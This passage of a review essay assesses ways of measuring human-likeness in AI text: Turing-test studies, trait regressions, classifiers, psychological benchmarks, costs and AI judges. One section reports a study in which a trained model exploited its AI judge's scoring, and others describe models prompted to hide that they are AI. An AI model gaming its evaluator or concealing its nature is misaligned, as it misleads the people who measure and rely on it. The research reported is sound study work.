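Lists of traits avoid reducing the result to a single number, but they can still rely on mistaken judges. GPT-5, which proposed HAL's traits, picked the wrong witness in 35% of the games. If it kept to its limit of five reasons per game, at least 930 of its 2,735 reasons came from games it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's stated reasons match its choices poorly.

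HAL has a partial defence, because its weights come from each witness's true identity and not from anyone's opinion, which is why nine supposed signs of a human got negative weights. But a regression can't add a trait that GPT-5 never mentioned. Li and colleagues' list, which leaves out interruptions, has the same limitation.

The weights also depend on the machines and people in the data. In the San Diego games, typing in lowercase was a sign of a human because many of the models wrote tidy sentences. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights reflect the norms of casual chat and aren't a universal measure of human-likeness. The woman whose long, informative paragraphs made Loebner Prize judges take her for a machine would probably do badly on HAL's score too. The score is useful for describing how one set of models differed from one set of people, but using it to define human writing would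 repeat those judges' mistake.

Training a model on a score adds the risk that the model learns to please whoever does the scoring. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, ran into this with a method that uses no list of traits at all. They trained a small model to write the next message of a particular person in a chat or on the forum Reddit. An AI judge compared each attempt with the person's real message and gave a score, *s*, from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the model's is). The reward was:

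reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

Wang and colleagues added the cap at 5 because, in early experiments, the model learned to write messages that the judge rated much more human than the real ones. They treated this as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge. With the cap, a score of 6 or 7 earns no more than a 5.

Their results suggest that verdicts can be useful to developers. An algorithm can use thousands of graded verdicts to improve a model even if nobody knows what was wrong with it. In chats, people picked the trained model's message over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% before this training. On Reddit, the figure rose from 41% to 50%. The model had trained against a different judge, so it had learned more than that judge's quirks.

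Even so, Wang and colleagues caution that a model may learn to exploit an AI judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human-like. If people share those blind spots, testing the model on people won't expose them. The verdicts also don't show what changed. The model's messages had little in common with what the person had said, which may be harmless, since anyone could say many different things at that point in a conversation. A developer would have to measure separately whether the model had captured the person's opinions or only their tone.

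### What the transcripts already hold

Defenders of the imitation game can point out that HAL's source data came from a Turing test. Jones and Bergen published every conversation, anonymized, with the judges' verdicts, confidence and reasons. Segersven and Henttonen asked for a reason after every answer, and Zhang and colleagues reported their results task by task. All three studies produced much more than a pass or a fail.

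This is a good reply, and it narrows the charge considerably. The verdict gives too little information, but the rules of the game don't require researchers to stop there. The game even has an advantage over a fixed list of traits. Jones and Bergen argued in 2023 that a live judge can adapt to a superficial trick, whereas a checklist stays the same until someone revises it. For example, a judge who talks to a voice system can interrupt it and hear what happens, even if interruption isn't on any list.

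But transcripts only help if someone analyses them, and headlines and leaderboards usually give just the percentage. Transcripts also contain only what the judges happened to bring up. The San Diego judges rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, so their transcripts are poor evidence of how human-like the models' reasoning is. Hasan and colleagues had to throw out half of the games before starting their analysis because those games were too short.

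## The computational Turing test: a classifier in place of judges

The trait lists still depended on judgments by raters or GPT-5 about what sounds human. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tried to avoid this by training a program to do the judging. In their view, human judges are subjective, miss subtle cues and can't check all the text that needs checking. Social scientists increasingly use language models to stand in for people, for example as the users of a simulated social network. They learn little from such a simulation if the artificial users don't write like real ones.

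### One reply in a given person's style

The team took real replies from X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. They used 20 replies from each of 250 people on X and 492 on Reddit. For Bluesky, they had 59 clusters of similar accounts instead of individuals. They gave a model the post that someone had replied to and asked it to write a one-sentence reply in that person's style. In the standard set-up, they also gave it a description of the person, which GPT-4o had written from 100 of their other replies.

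All nine models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a version of Llama 3.1, had 70 billion. Four were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The other five were trained further, mostly to follow instructions as an assistant does.

The main measure is detectability, which is how often a classifier can tell a model's replies from human messages. The researchers mixed equal numbers of each and used part of the mixture to train a classifier built on BERT, a small language model often used for sorting texts. They then measured its accuracy on the rest. Guessing gives 50%, so the replies count as human-like if accuracy is near 50%, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

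Next, the researchers measured how similar in meaning each reply was to the one the person had written. A program turned both into lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Neither score shows where the texts differ, so a second classifier used only features that people can interpret, such as word length, emojis, hashtags, sentiment and toxicity (how hostile a message is). The researchers also compared how often people and models used words from 194 topics and emotions. The approach resembles the Hamburg group's 12-feature model but uses many more features.

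### What gave the models away

With the standard prompt, the BERT classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Pagan and colleagues then improved the set-up in steps. Giving the models ten of the person's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same person lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description of the person made almost no difference. Further training on the human messages helped some instruction-tuned models but made several base models easier to detect.

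With the base models' best set-ups, the classifier's accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85%. Having each model write 20 replies and keeping the most human-sounding one lowered accuracy by roughly another 5 to 10 points, to the 70–80% that the paper reports as its main result. No model brought accuracy down to 50%.

The descriptions did not help, whereas the San Diego persona prompt fooled people. But that prompt spelled out how to type, and it did not fool the detector GPTZero.

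Base models were harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the small models, but a single large model is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Better prompts also changed which features distinguished the models' text from people's. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the best clues at first, but average word length later overtook them. Toxicity remained a strong clue on X and Reddit. Most differences in topic shrank, and on X only three of the nine models still differed significantly from people on any topic. The remaining differences often involved positive emotion on Bluesky and X, and negative emotion on Reddit.

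### Sounding human or saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues consider their most important finding to be a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the person said. They illustrate it with the 20 replies that each model wrote to the same post. From these, they picked the reply that the readable-feature classifier rated most likely to be human and, separately, the reply closest in meaning to the real one.

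As an invented example, suppose someone posts that the city will close its library on Sundays, and the real reply is "so when are people with jobs supposed to go". Three of the model's 20 attempts might score as follows:

| Candidate reply | Chance of being human, by the classifier | Similarity to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| "lol of course they are" | 80% | 0.15 |
| "Sunday closures will hurt people who work during the week." | 20% | 0.70 |
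| "What a shame, libraries are a wonderful resource!" | 10% | 0.35 |

A reply chosen by style would suit almost any bad news, while one chosen by meaning makes the right complaint but sounds like a press release.

In the real experiment, the median similarities were:

| Platform | No selection | Most human-sounding of 20 | Closest in meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
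| X | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

(One caption in the paper gives 0.26 for Bluesky without selection.)

These figures don't show that the two aims conflict. The replies chosen as most human-sounding were about as similar in meaning to the real reply as unselected ones. Replies chosen by meaning were no easier to detect than unselected ones, and sometimes harder. The two methods picked the same reply 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If human-sounding replies tended to be far from the real one in meaning, the overlap would be below 5%.

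So the two qualities look roughly unrelated, and the best reply by one standard is seldom the best by the other. If they are unrelated, an average of 0.8 replies per set of 20 will be in the top fifth for both (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who wanted both qualities could look for those replies.

The prompts are better evidence of a trade-off, because the set-ups that made replies hardest to detect also made them less similar to the real ones. Similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. These drops are small, and it isn't clear what a good score would be, because people can answer the same post in many ways. Someone who answered it again a week later might write something quite different from their first reply.

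### Why assistants write less like people

Other research supports the finding about base models. As summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues had six models continue human texts and found that base versions of Llama wrote more like people than the instruction-tuned versions did. The instruction-tuned models used clauses built on words like "making" or "showing" two to five times as often as people did.

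Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, offer an explanation. Developers train assistants to give the answers people prefer, and these may not be the answers people would give. If a model starts out answering exactly as people do, preference training changes the share of each answer in this way:

new share ∝ human share × exp(reward / β)

The reward is higher for answers people like better, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With β = 1 and some invented rewards:

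| Kind of answer | Share of people's answers | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 0 | 28% |
| Medium | 30% | 1 | 38% |
| Thorough | 10% | 2 | 34% |

A person might write any one of these answers, so a judge who read only one might notice nothing odd. But the model now gives thorough answers more than three times as often as people do.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen and Llama on answers that people had written and voted on. The more weight they gave to popular answers, the less probability the models assigned to new human answers. The probability also fell when they favoured unpopular answers or assigned the weights at random. Any uneven weighting distorts the mix of answers, even when people wrote all the training data. These results don't prove that preferences caused the differences between Pagan and colleagues' models, since developers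 often also train assistants on machine-written text.

### What the classifier would score on two groups of people

A classifier has advantages over a panel of judges. Other researchers can repeat the test with the published code, the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about chatbots, and developers can use the readable features to see what they might change. However, someone has to train a new classifier for each system. An accuracy of 75% is also harder to interpret, because Pagan and colleagues don't report how accurately a classifier can tell human text from other human text.

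That figure would depend on which people are compared. A classifier should score about 50% on two random halves of the r/politics users, but it could probably separate Reddit users from X users quite well.

A classifier can tell some groups of human writers apart with close to 100% accuracy. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) compared student reports written before ChatGPT, published articles by statisticians, and machine-written academic prose. The classifier, which used 66 features of grammar and style, mistook only five of about 170 student reports for expert writing and no expert article for a student's. Students and experts are both human, so high accuracy alone can't show that a text isn't human-like.

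The students and experts wrote different kinds of document, which made them easier to separate. Pagan and colleagues' comparison may have a milder form of the same problem. Their human examples were random messages from the training data, not the real replies to the posts that the models answered. The researchers also asked the models for a single sentence, a limit the human writers didn't have. They could check how much this matters by training the classifier to separate the real replies from the random human messages. If it scored well above 50%, the models would be easier to detect partly because of how the researchers chose the texts.

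Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, included a human baseline. They counted 67 features in each text and measured the distance between collections of 600 texts with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for two identical distributions. Two samples of human writing of the same kind were nearly always less than about 0.0025 apart. The texts from all seven instruction-tuned models were further than that from human writing in all five kinds of text: conversation, academic papers, how-to guides, stories and news. Conversation was one of the hardest to imitate. The ranking of the models changed with the kind of text, and larger models weren't consistently closer to human writing.

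This shows that the models differed from people by more than random sampling would explain. But two random samples from one collection make a very strict baseline. The human news stories all came from the BBC, and another broadcaster's stories might fail the test too.

A comparison between individuals is more lenient. In Gupta and Ishihara (2026), *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, the models were much stronger than Pagan and colleagues' and the texts much longer. Six models read three product reviews by one person and wrote a new review of 600 to 900 words in that person's style, about a different kind of product. A program that measures writing style gave these average distances:

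| Reviews compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two by the same person | 0.20 |
| Two by different people | 0.37 |
| A person's and Gemini 3 Pro's imitation | 0.30 |
| A person's and Claude Opus 4.5's imitation | 0.38 |
| A person's and the other four models' imitations | 0.44 to 0.49 |

Four of the models were further from the person they were imitating than a random stranger was, and Claude was about as far as the stranger. Gemini did better, largely by copying. With each of two prompts, around 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. So the gap also appears with larger models and longer texts, at least when the model has only three samples to learn from. The study covered only the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, so results might differ for less consistent writers.

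### Differences that readers do and don't notice

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the computational test, had 203 people compare real Reddit conversations with machine-written ones. They picked the real one 61% of the time overall, and only 56% when the other came from Llama 3 70B. Pagan and colleagues cite this as evidence that people miss what a classifier can detect. However, the two studies used different models and texts, and the classifier judged single replies rather than conversations. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. It ran two automatic detectors on the kind of texts its human judges had seen, and the detectors were right 88% of the time, clearly more often than the people.

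Greater accuracy doesn't make a classifier a better measure of human-likeness. Average word length was the most useful clue in the optimised replies, but nobody would doubt that a friend had written a message just because its words averaged half a letter longer than usual. If a developer removed that difference, the score would improve, but readers might not notice.

Readers do seem to notice emotional tone. About half of the participants who were best at recognising the Reddit conversations said the machine-written ones lacked sarcasm, irony or humour. Others mentioned excessive politeness or agreement. Some of the lasting differences in toxicity and emotion that Pagan and colleagues found therefore probably matter to readers. A measure could give more weight to features that change people's verdicts, but it would then depend on judges again.

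### Predicting people's answers

Another way to do without judges is to give models psychological experiments that people have already done and compare the answers. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this in *HLB*, comparing 20 models with more than 2,000 people on ten language experiments. This resembles French's idea of polling people before questioning a machine, except that no interrogator has to give a verdict.

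The broadest test of this kind is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. A model reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score is:

score = average of −ln(probability of the person's actual response)

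Lower scores are better. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. One person rejected "seaplane". A model that gave the correct answer a 99% probability would score −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6 on that response, while a model that gave it 90% would score −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.3. To score well, a model has to predict mistakes about as often as people make them.

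Base models almost always predicted people better than versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The gap was small on average, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but it has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases base models learned.

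Telling a model the participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely helped, which fits the weak effect that descriptions had in Pagan and colleagues' work. But further training isn't always harmful. Centaur, a model trained on some of the human responses, became better at predicting people's responses in experiments that were not in its training data.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) show in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* that a model can become less human-like by answering more accurately than people do. They asked people and 31 models about confusing sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." When asked whether the man hunted the deer, most people say yes, though the sentence doesn't say so. Across seven kinds of difficult sentence, people were right 28% of the time and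 GPT-5 66%, or 89% when it could reason at length first.

The researchers also wrote an easier version of each sentence. People did better on the easier versions, and so did models of middling ability. The weakest models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both, so neither group showed the human pattern. The raw scores exaggerate the difference between people and models, because people saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence at once.

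Experiments like these need human answers as the standard, which many AI benchmarks lack. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and social life. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 70% of the time. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the whole spread of people's answers, including their disagreements and doubts.

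Results also depend on the choice of experiment. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models agreed with people more than base models did when judging how similar things are. Larger models also agreed more, whereas size made no difference to how detectable the replies in Pagan and colleagues' study were. An instruction-tuned model may therefore group things much as people do and still poorly predict the mistakes people make when reading.

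## Testing the next model: people, money and comparability

Once researchers have a set of human answers, they can compare new models against it without recruiting more people. The imitation game needs new people for every model, and a model may not be available for long. Jones and Bergen ran their 15-minute games with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so these games differed from the earlier ones in both model and length. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the results don't show which change lowered the win rate.

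Llama 3.1, which played at both lengths, is a better case because Meta published it for download, so anyone with a copy can test it again. But the longer games took place months after the shorter ones, and by then people had got used to newer chatbots. Some of the fall in Llama's win rate could therefore be due to a change in the judges.

The GPT-5 result may be hard to repeat too. The researchers accessed the model under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can point to a newer version at any time. Someone who uses the same name a year later may be testing a different model.

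### What a game costs

Jones and Bergen paid each online participant $13.75 for about 50 minutes. They recruited 169 people and kept 158, who produced 576 games for the analysis. A rough estimate of the pay per game is:

158 × $13.75 / 576 ≈ $3.77

The cost per game rises to about $4.03 if all 169 people were paid. The students in the other pool played for course credit. A 15-minute game costs more, since paying two people at the same hourly rate comes to $8.25 for their playing time alone.

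The number of games depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose a system's true win rate is *p*, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% level, that it differs from 50%. The number of games needed is roughly:

*n* = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

For a win rate of 60%, this gives ((0.98 + 0.412) / 0.10)² ≈ 194 games. Halving the distance from chance roughly quadruples the number, so a win rate of 55% takes about 780. To tell two systems apart, the experimenter needs this many games for each:

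*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between win rates of 56% and 60% takes about 2,400 games per system. The table converts the numbers of games into people and pay at the San Diego rates. It also includes a test to show that a machine's win rate is within five percentage points of 50%, with the number of games calculated by assuming the true rate is exactly 50%.

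| Question | Games | People | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a system that wins 60% of its games differ from chance? | 190 | 50 | $730 |
| Does a system that wins 55% differ from chance? | 780 | 210 | $3,000 |
| Is a system within five points of 50%? | 860 | 230 | $3,200 |
| Is a system that wins 60% better than one that wins 56%? | 4,800 | 1,300 | $18,000 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the recruitment website's fees, the researchers' time and the games needed for a control such as ELIZA, which was used in 95 of the 396 games in the 15-minute study. They also depend on every verdict being independent. In the five-minute study, each judge met a given system at most once. If a judge played all four games against the same model, the verdicts would probably be related, and the experimenter would need more of them.

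The 15-minute study had about 150 games for each language model. That gives an 80% probability of detecting a win rate 11 points from chance, but GPT-5's win rate was only nine points away, and its result was barely significant. The study was far too small to show whether GPT-5's 59% was really better than Llama's 56%.

### The price of a laboratory

The Canterbury games used up participants much faster. Temtsin and colleagues started with 210 people in 84 games and ended with 185 people in 74 games, after losing two games to problems with OpenAI's servers and eight because participants misunderstood their roles. Each person played only once, and half of the games had no machine in them.

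The team recommends allowing about 44 minutes per game, which would have been enough for 97% of the games it ran. Paying 185 people for that time at San Diego's hourly rate would cost about $2,240. That would cover 74 games, while Jones and Bergen paid their online participants about the same amount for 576.

A laboratory study with 200 machine games and 200 games between a man and a woman would need 1,000 people. If the laboratory could hold only one game at a time, the games would take 293 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks, not counting consent forms, practice and debriefing.

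Three-fifths of the Canterbury participants were there for the games with the man. Temtsin and colleagues accept that some researchers will prefer to compare a machine's score with chance, because those games take considerable effort and the men's score did not differ significantly from 50%. They still recommend including the games with the man, since this is closer to what Turing described. A team that plays only the machine games could plan for about 23 minutes each, which was long enough for 90% of the machine games at Canterbury.

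To choose a model, they first screened the available chatbots by asking "Are you a bot?" and "Are you a man or a woman?", and ruled out any that admitted to being a machine or wouldn't give a sex. The GPT-4 family did best, and they picked GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-4 because it was cheaper.

Paying participants is a modest obstacle for online games, since even the comparison between 56% and 60% costs less than many research grants. Getting participants together is harder, because every three-party game needs two people who are free at the same moment, and if one gives up, the other can't play. The San Diego participants waited in an online lobby for up to five minutes until the software found them a partner.

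The judges should also be new to the game. Practice may matter even within a session, because the online judges' accuracy was related to how many games they had completed, though the students' was not. Jones and Bergen excluded people who had already taken part, so a comparison that uses 1,300 people removes them all from the pool for the next one.

### Why last year's scores can't be reused

If the judges stay the same, testers can avoid retesting older models by comparing the new model's win rate with their published scores. But Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly as people's ideas of humans and machines change. Li and colleagues expect the test to become harder to pass as the public gets to know AI better, and recommend recalibrating it periodically. The test could also become easier for some models. For example, if people came to believe that machines can't be rude, a rude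 machine would pass more easily.

Suppose a model won 56% of its games in 2025 and a different model wins 60% in 2027. Both studies also included the same copy of Llama, which won 50% in 2025 but only 42% in 2027. The judges have become harder to fool, so the new model's lead over the old one is closer to 12 points than to the four-point difference in their win rates. If Llama's win rate had risen to 58% instead, the new model would be about four points worse than the old one.

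A shared reference of this kind makes comparison possible, but the result then depends on four win rates, each with its own margin of error. Detecting a four-point difference takes about 4,800 games per win rate. At San Diego rates, the total pay for all four would be about $72,000. Part of that would already have been spent if the earlier study had been large enough, but no existing study is.

The correction also assumes that a change in judges affects every system equally, which is unlikely. If Finns learned that ChatGPT writes fluent colloquial language, a model with a slangy persona would lose much of its advantage, while ELIZA's win rate might not change. The reference should therefore resemble the models under test, but the closest match is often a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. Researchers can keep Llama and ELIZA indefinitely, but both will resemble new models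 less each year.

### How far behind the results are

By November 2026, Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Published results from live text games lag well behind that:

| Model | Released | Result published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, San Diego | February 2025 | March 2025 | 1 month |
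| GPT-5, San Diego | August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | December 2025 | September 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Canterbury | November 2023 | January 2025 | 14 months |
| Llama 3 70B, six-task study | April 2024 | October 2026 | 30 months |

The dates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-Turbo are those of the first public version, and the dates for the others are those of the publication described earlier. The six-task study's other live opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was older still. Antipov (2026) reports in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* that the judges' perfect score against it came from only ten conversations. That score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

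ChatGPT 5.2, which Segersven and Henttonen tested, seems to be the newest model with a published result from live text games. No such result seems to exist for any of the Gemini 4 models.

The first row shows that the game itself needn't take long. Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results about a month after the model came out, and much of the delay in other cases probably came from writing, review and publication. Not every release needs testing, since many are cheaper or faster versions of the same model. But the journal version of the GPT-4.5 study appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn the model, so journal readers could no longer check the result.

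Temtsin and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that progress in language models is now incremental, so several generations may pass before such a demanding test is worth repeating. This argument is hard to reconcile with their own call for regular re-testing, or with ChatGPT 5.2 writing its own persona a little over a year after GPT-4.5 had needed one from researchers.

Results from people who only read conversations can appear sooner. *Stephanie2*, published in January 2026, includes GPT-5.2, which was then about a month old. The paper's chat system, also called Stephanie2, uses a language model and decides when to wait and when to send another message. Twelve volunteers continued chats with this system and its predecessor, each running on three models. Other people then read the conversations and tried to identify the AI.

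Readers failed to identify GPT-5.2 in 36% of cases with the older system and 50% with the newer one. The study had 247 questionnaires with two conversations each. If the conversations were spread evenly over the six combinations of system and model, each combination got only about 82 verdicts, so the gain could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did at least as well with the newer system, at 56%. If the gain is real, researchers would have to repeat the test whenever the software around a model changes, even if the model stays the same.

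### Public games and shared rooms

One way to find enough people is to make the test fun. In 2023, the online game Human or Not? attracted about 1.5 million players, who had more than 10 million conversations. Players chatted for two minutes at a time and then guessed whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. Temtsin and colleagues report that players identified the chatbots 60% of the time.

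Ten million conversations would be enough to measure differences far smaller than four points, and players don't need to be paid. But two minutes is very short, and this was a two-party game. The human players were also judges, and some deliberately acted like chatbots to mislead their partners, which makes them a poor standard of comparison. The 60% is a joint score for a group of chatbots, so it can't be used as a reference score for any one of them.

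A public game that stayed open could be more useful for tracking changes in judges than for testing models. If it always included the same copy of an open model, changes in that model's score would reflect changes in judges' expectations. They might also reflect changes in who was playing, as casual visitors left and enthusiasts stayed. Li and colleagues designed their speech game partly for repeated testing over time.

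*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reduces the number of people needed in another way, by putting four participants, some human and some AI, in one chat room where everyone judges everyone else. Two people in a three-party game produce one verdict about one machine, but in a room with two machines they would produce four, because each person would judge both machines.

The 17 people in the study correctly identified the humans in the room 72% of the time. An answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else. With three other participants to classify, there are eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The AI participants were less accurate than the people. The AIs' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, which may have helped people spot them, but people's accuracy differed little between wordier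 and terser models.

The savings come with less thorough questioning, because a judge in a room of four can't give any one witness full attention. One participant's question may also expose a machine to everybody else, so four verdicts from the same room are less independent than four from separate games and provide less evidence.

### Chatbots as judges

An AI judge is always available and never gets bored. Hager and colleagues reused San Diego's transcripts, so they didn't have to recruit anyone. This is a cheap way to test new judges, but the transcripts include only the original witnesses. To test a new witness, someone has to hold new conversations with it.

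In *When machines judge humanness*, a Paris study published in a journal in October 2026, the AI judges held the conversations themselves. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked an unknown partner up to ten questions and then decided whether it was a human or an AI. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, counts 238 tests and 1,714 questions. The human partners were 20 members of the research group, and the AI partners were the same seven models.

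The judges caught an AI three times. Müller counts this out of all 238 tests, but only 98 had an AI partner, and Agarwal (2026) uses that figure in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*. The numbers are consistent with a design in which every judge met each of the 20 people once and each of the seven models twice, once with a short prompt and once with a detailed one. The short prompt told the model to hide that it was an AI and sound human. The detailed one also asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers and occasional small mistakes. The judges caught only models with the short prompt, in 3 of 49 tests (6.1%).

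On average, the judges gave AI partners an 88% chance of being human and actual humans only 78%, a significant difference. If they had been forced to choose between an AI and a person, they would probably have picked the AI as the human more often, as the San Diego judges did with GPT-4.5.

The chatbots asked mostly about inner and social life, with 14% of the questions about feelings and 13% about memories. They most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality seemed (26%) or how believable its emotions were (25%). When the judges caught an AI, they relied mainly on how structured and uniform its answers were, although the detailed prompt included instructions to avoid such answers.

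These models date from early 2025, and newer ones judge San Diego's transcripts much better, so 3 in 98 no longer reflects what AI judges can do. The two-party format also let the early 2025 models call everyone human. The human sample is narrow, because 20 colleagues who know the purpose of the study may not talk to a chatbot the way other people would.

A better AI judge would still replace only one of the two people in a three-party game, because the judge needs a human witness for comparison. Researchers could reuse recorded human answers if the judge always asked the same questions, but then the judge couldn't follow up on a suspicious reply.

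Researchers can keep the same copy of an open AI judge for years, so its expectations, unlike people's, won't change, and a model tested in 2027 would face the same judge as one tested in 2025. But people's beliefs would keep changing, and the fixed judge would gradually stop predicting their verdicts. Researchers would have to recruit people again to find out when that had happened. They would need to check the persona models in particular, since GPT-5.5 picked the human in most of San Diego's persona games and people didn't.

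### Machines that imitate each other

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, take people out of the game altogether. One model, B, acts as the judge. Half the time it talks to another copy of itself, and half the time to a different model, A, which is pretending to be B. A passes if:

chance that B is right ≤ ½ + ε

Here ε is a small allowance for doing slightly better than guessing. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro posed as Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude had to work out whether it was talking to itself. Claude accused its partner of performing "Claude-ness", and Gemini admitted it. Claude was still suspicious, but it wrongly concluded that it was talking to itself because it thought such honesty was typical of Claude.

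The researchers had nine models play each other and gave each a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores divided the models into stronger and weaker groups, in agreement with standard benchmarks. The judges invent their own questions, so the test needs no fixed set, and a better imitator forces the judge to ask harder ones. A tenth model could be added with 18 new pairings, without recruiting anyone. Computing time still costs money, and the team chose older models partly to keep the experiments affordable.

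The test no longer uses people as the standard. A model that imitates Claude perfectly has shown that it can act like Claude, which may be very different from acting like a person. The judges also asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than people do in ordinary Turing tests. Agreement with benchmarks is good evidence that the scores track ability, but a more able model does not always seem more human. GPT-4o was far more able than ELIZA and fooled the San Diego judges no more often.

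The researchers' theory does suggest a possible short cut. Suppose an old model, B, has passed against people, and a new model, A, can pass for B. If passing carried over from one link to the next, A would pass against people too, and nobody would have to recruit new judges. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that it does carry over under certain conditions, with this allowance for the final link:

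ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

Here, α is B's advantage over guessing when it judges A, and β is people's advantage over guessing when they judge B. ζ is the minimum chance that B, while judging A, will ask A to imitate a human and then question it as a human judge would. γ allows for how far B's questioning differs from a real person's, and δ allows for the possibility that A imitates a human worse when asked directly than when it is already posing as B.

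Suppose B beats guessing by only two percentage points (α = 0.02), people beat B by five (β = 0.05), and B starts a human imitation game one time in ten (ζ = 0.1). Even if γ and δ are both zero, ε is 0.02/0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. The theorem then guarantees only that people will be right about A at most 75% of the time, and a machine that judges identify that often has failed by most standards.

The bigger obstacle is showing that γ is small, because researchers would have to establish that B questions witnesses almost exactly as people do. They would need human judges for that, and would need them again once people had learned to ask different questions.
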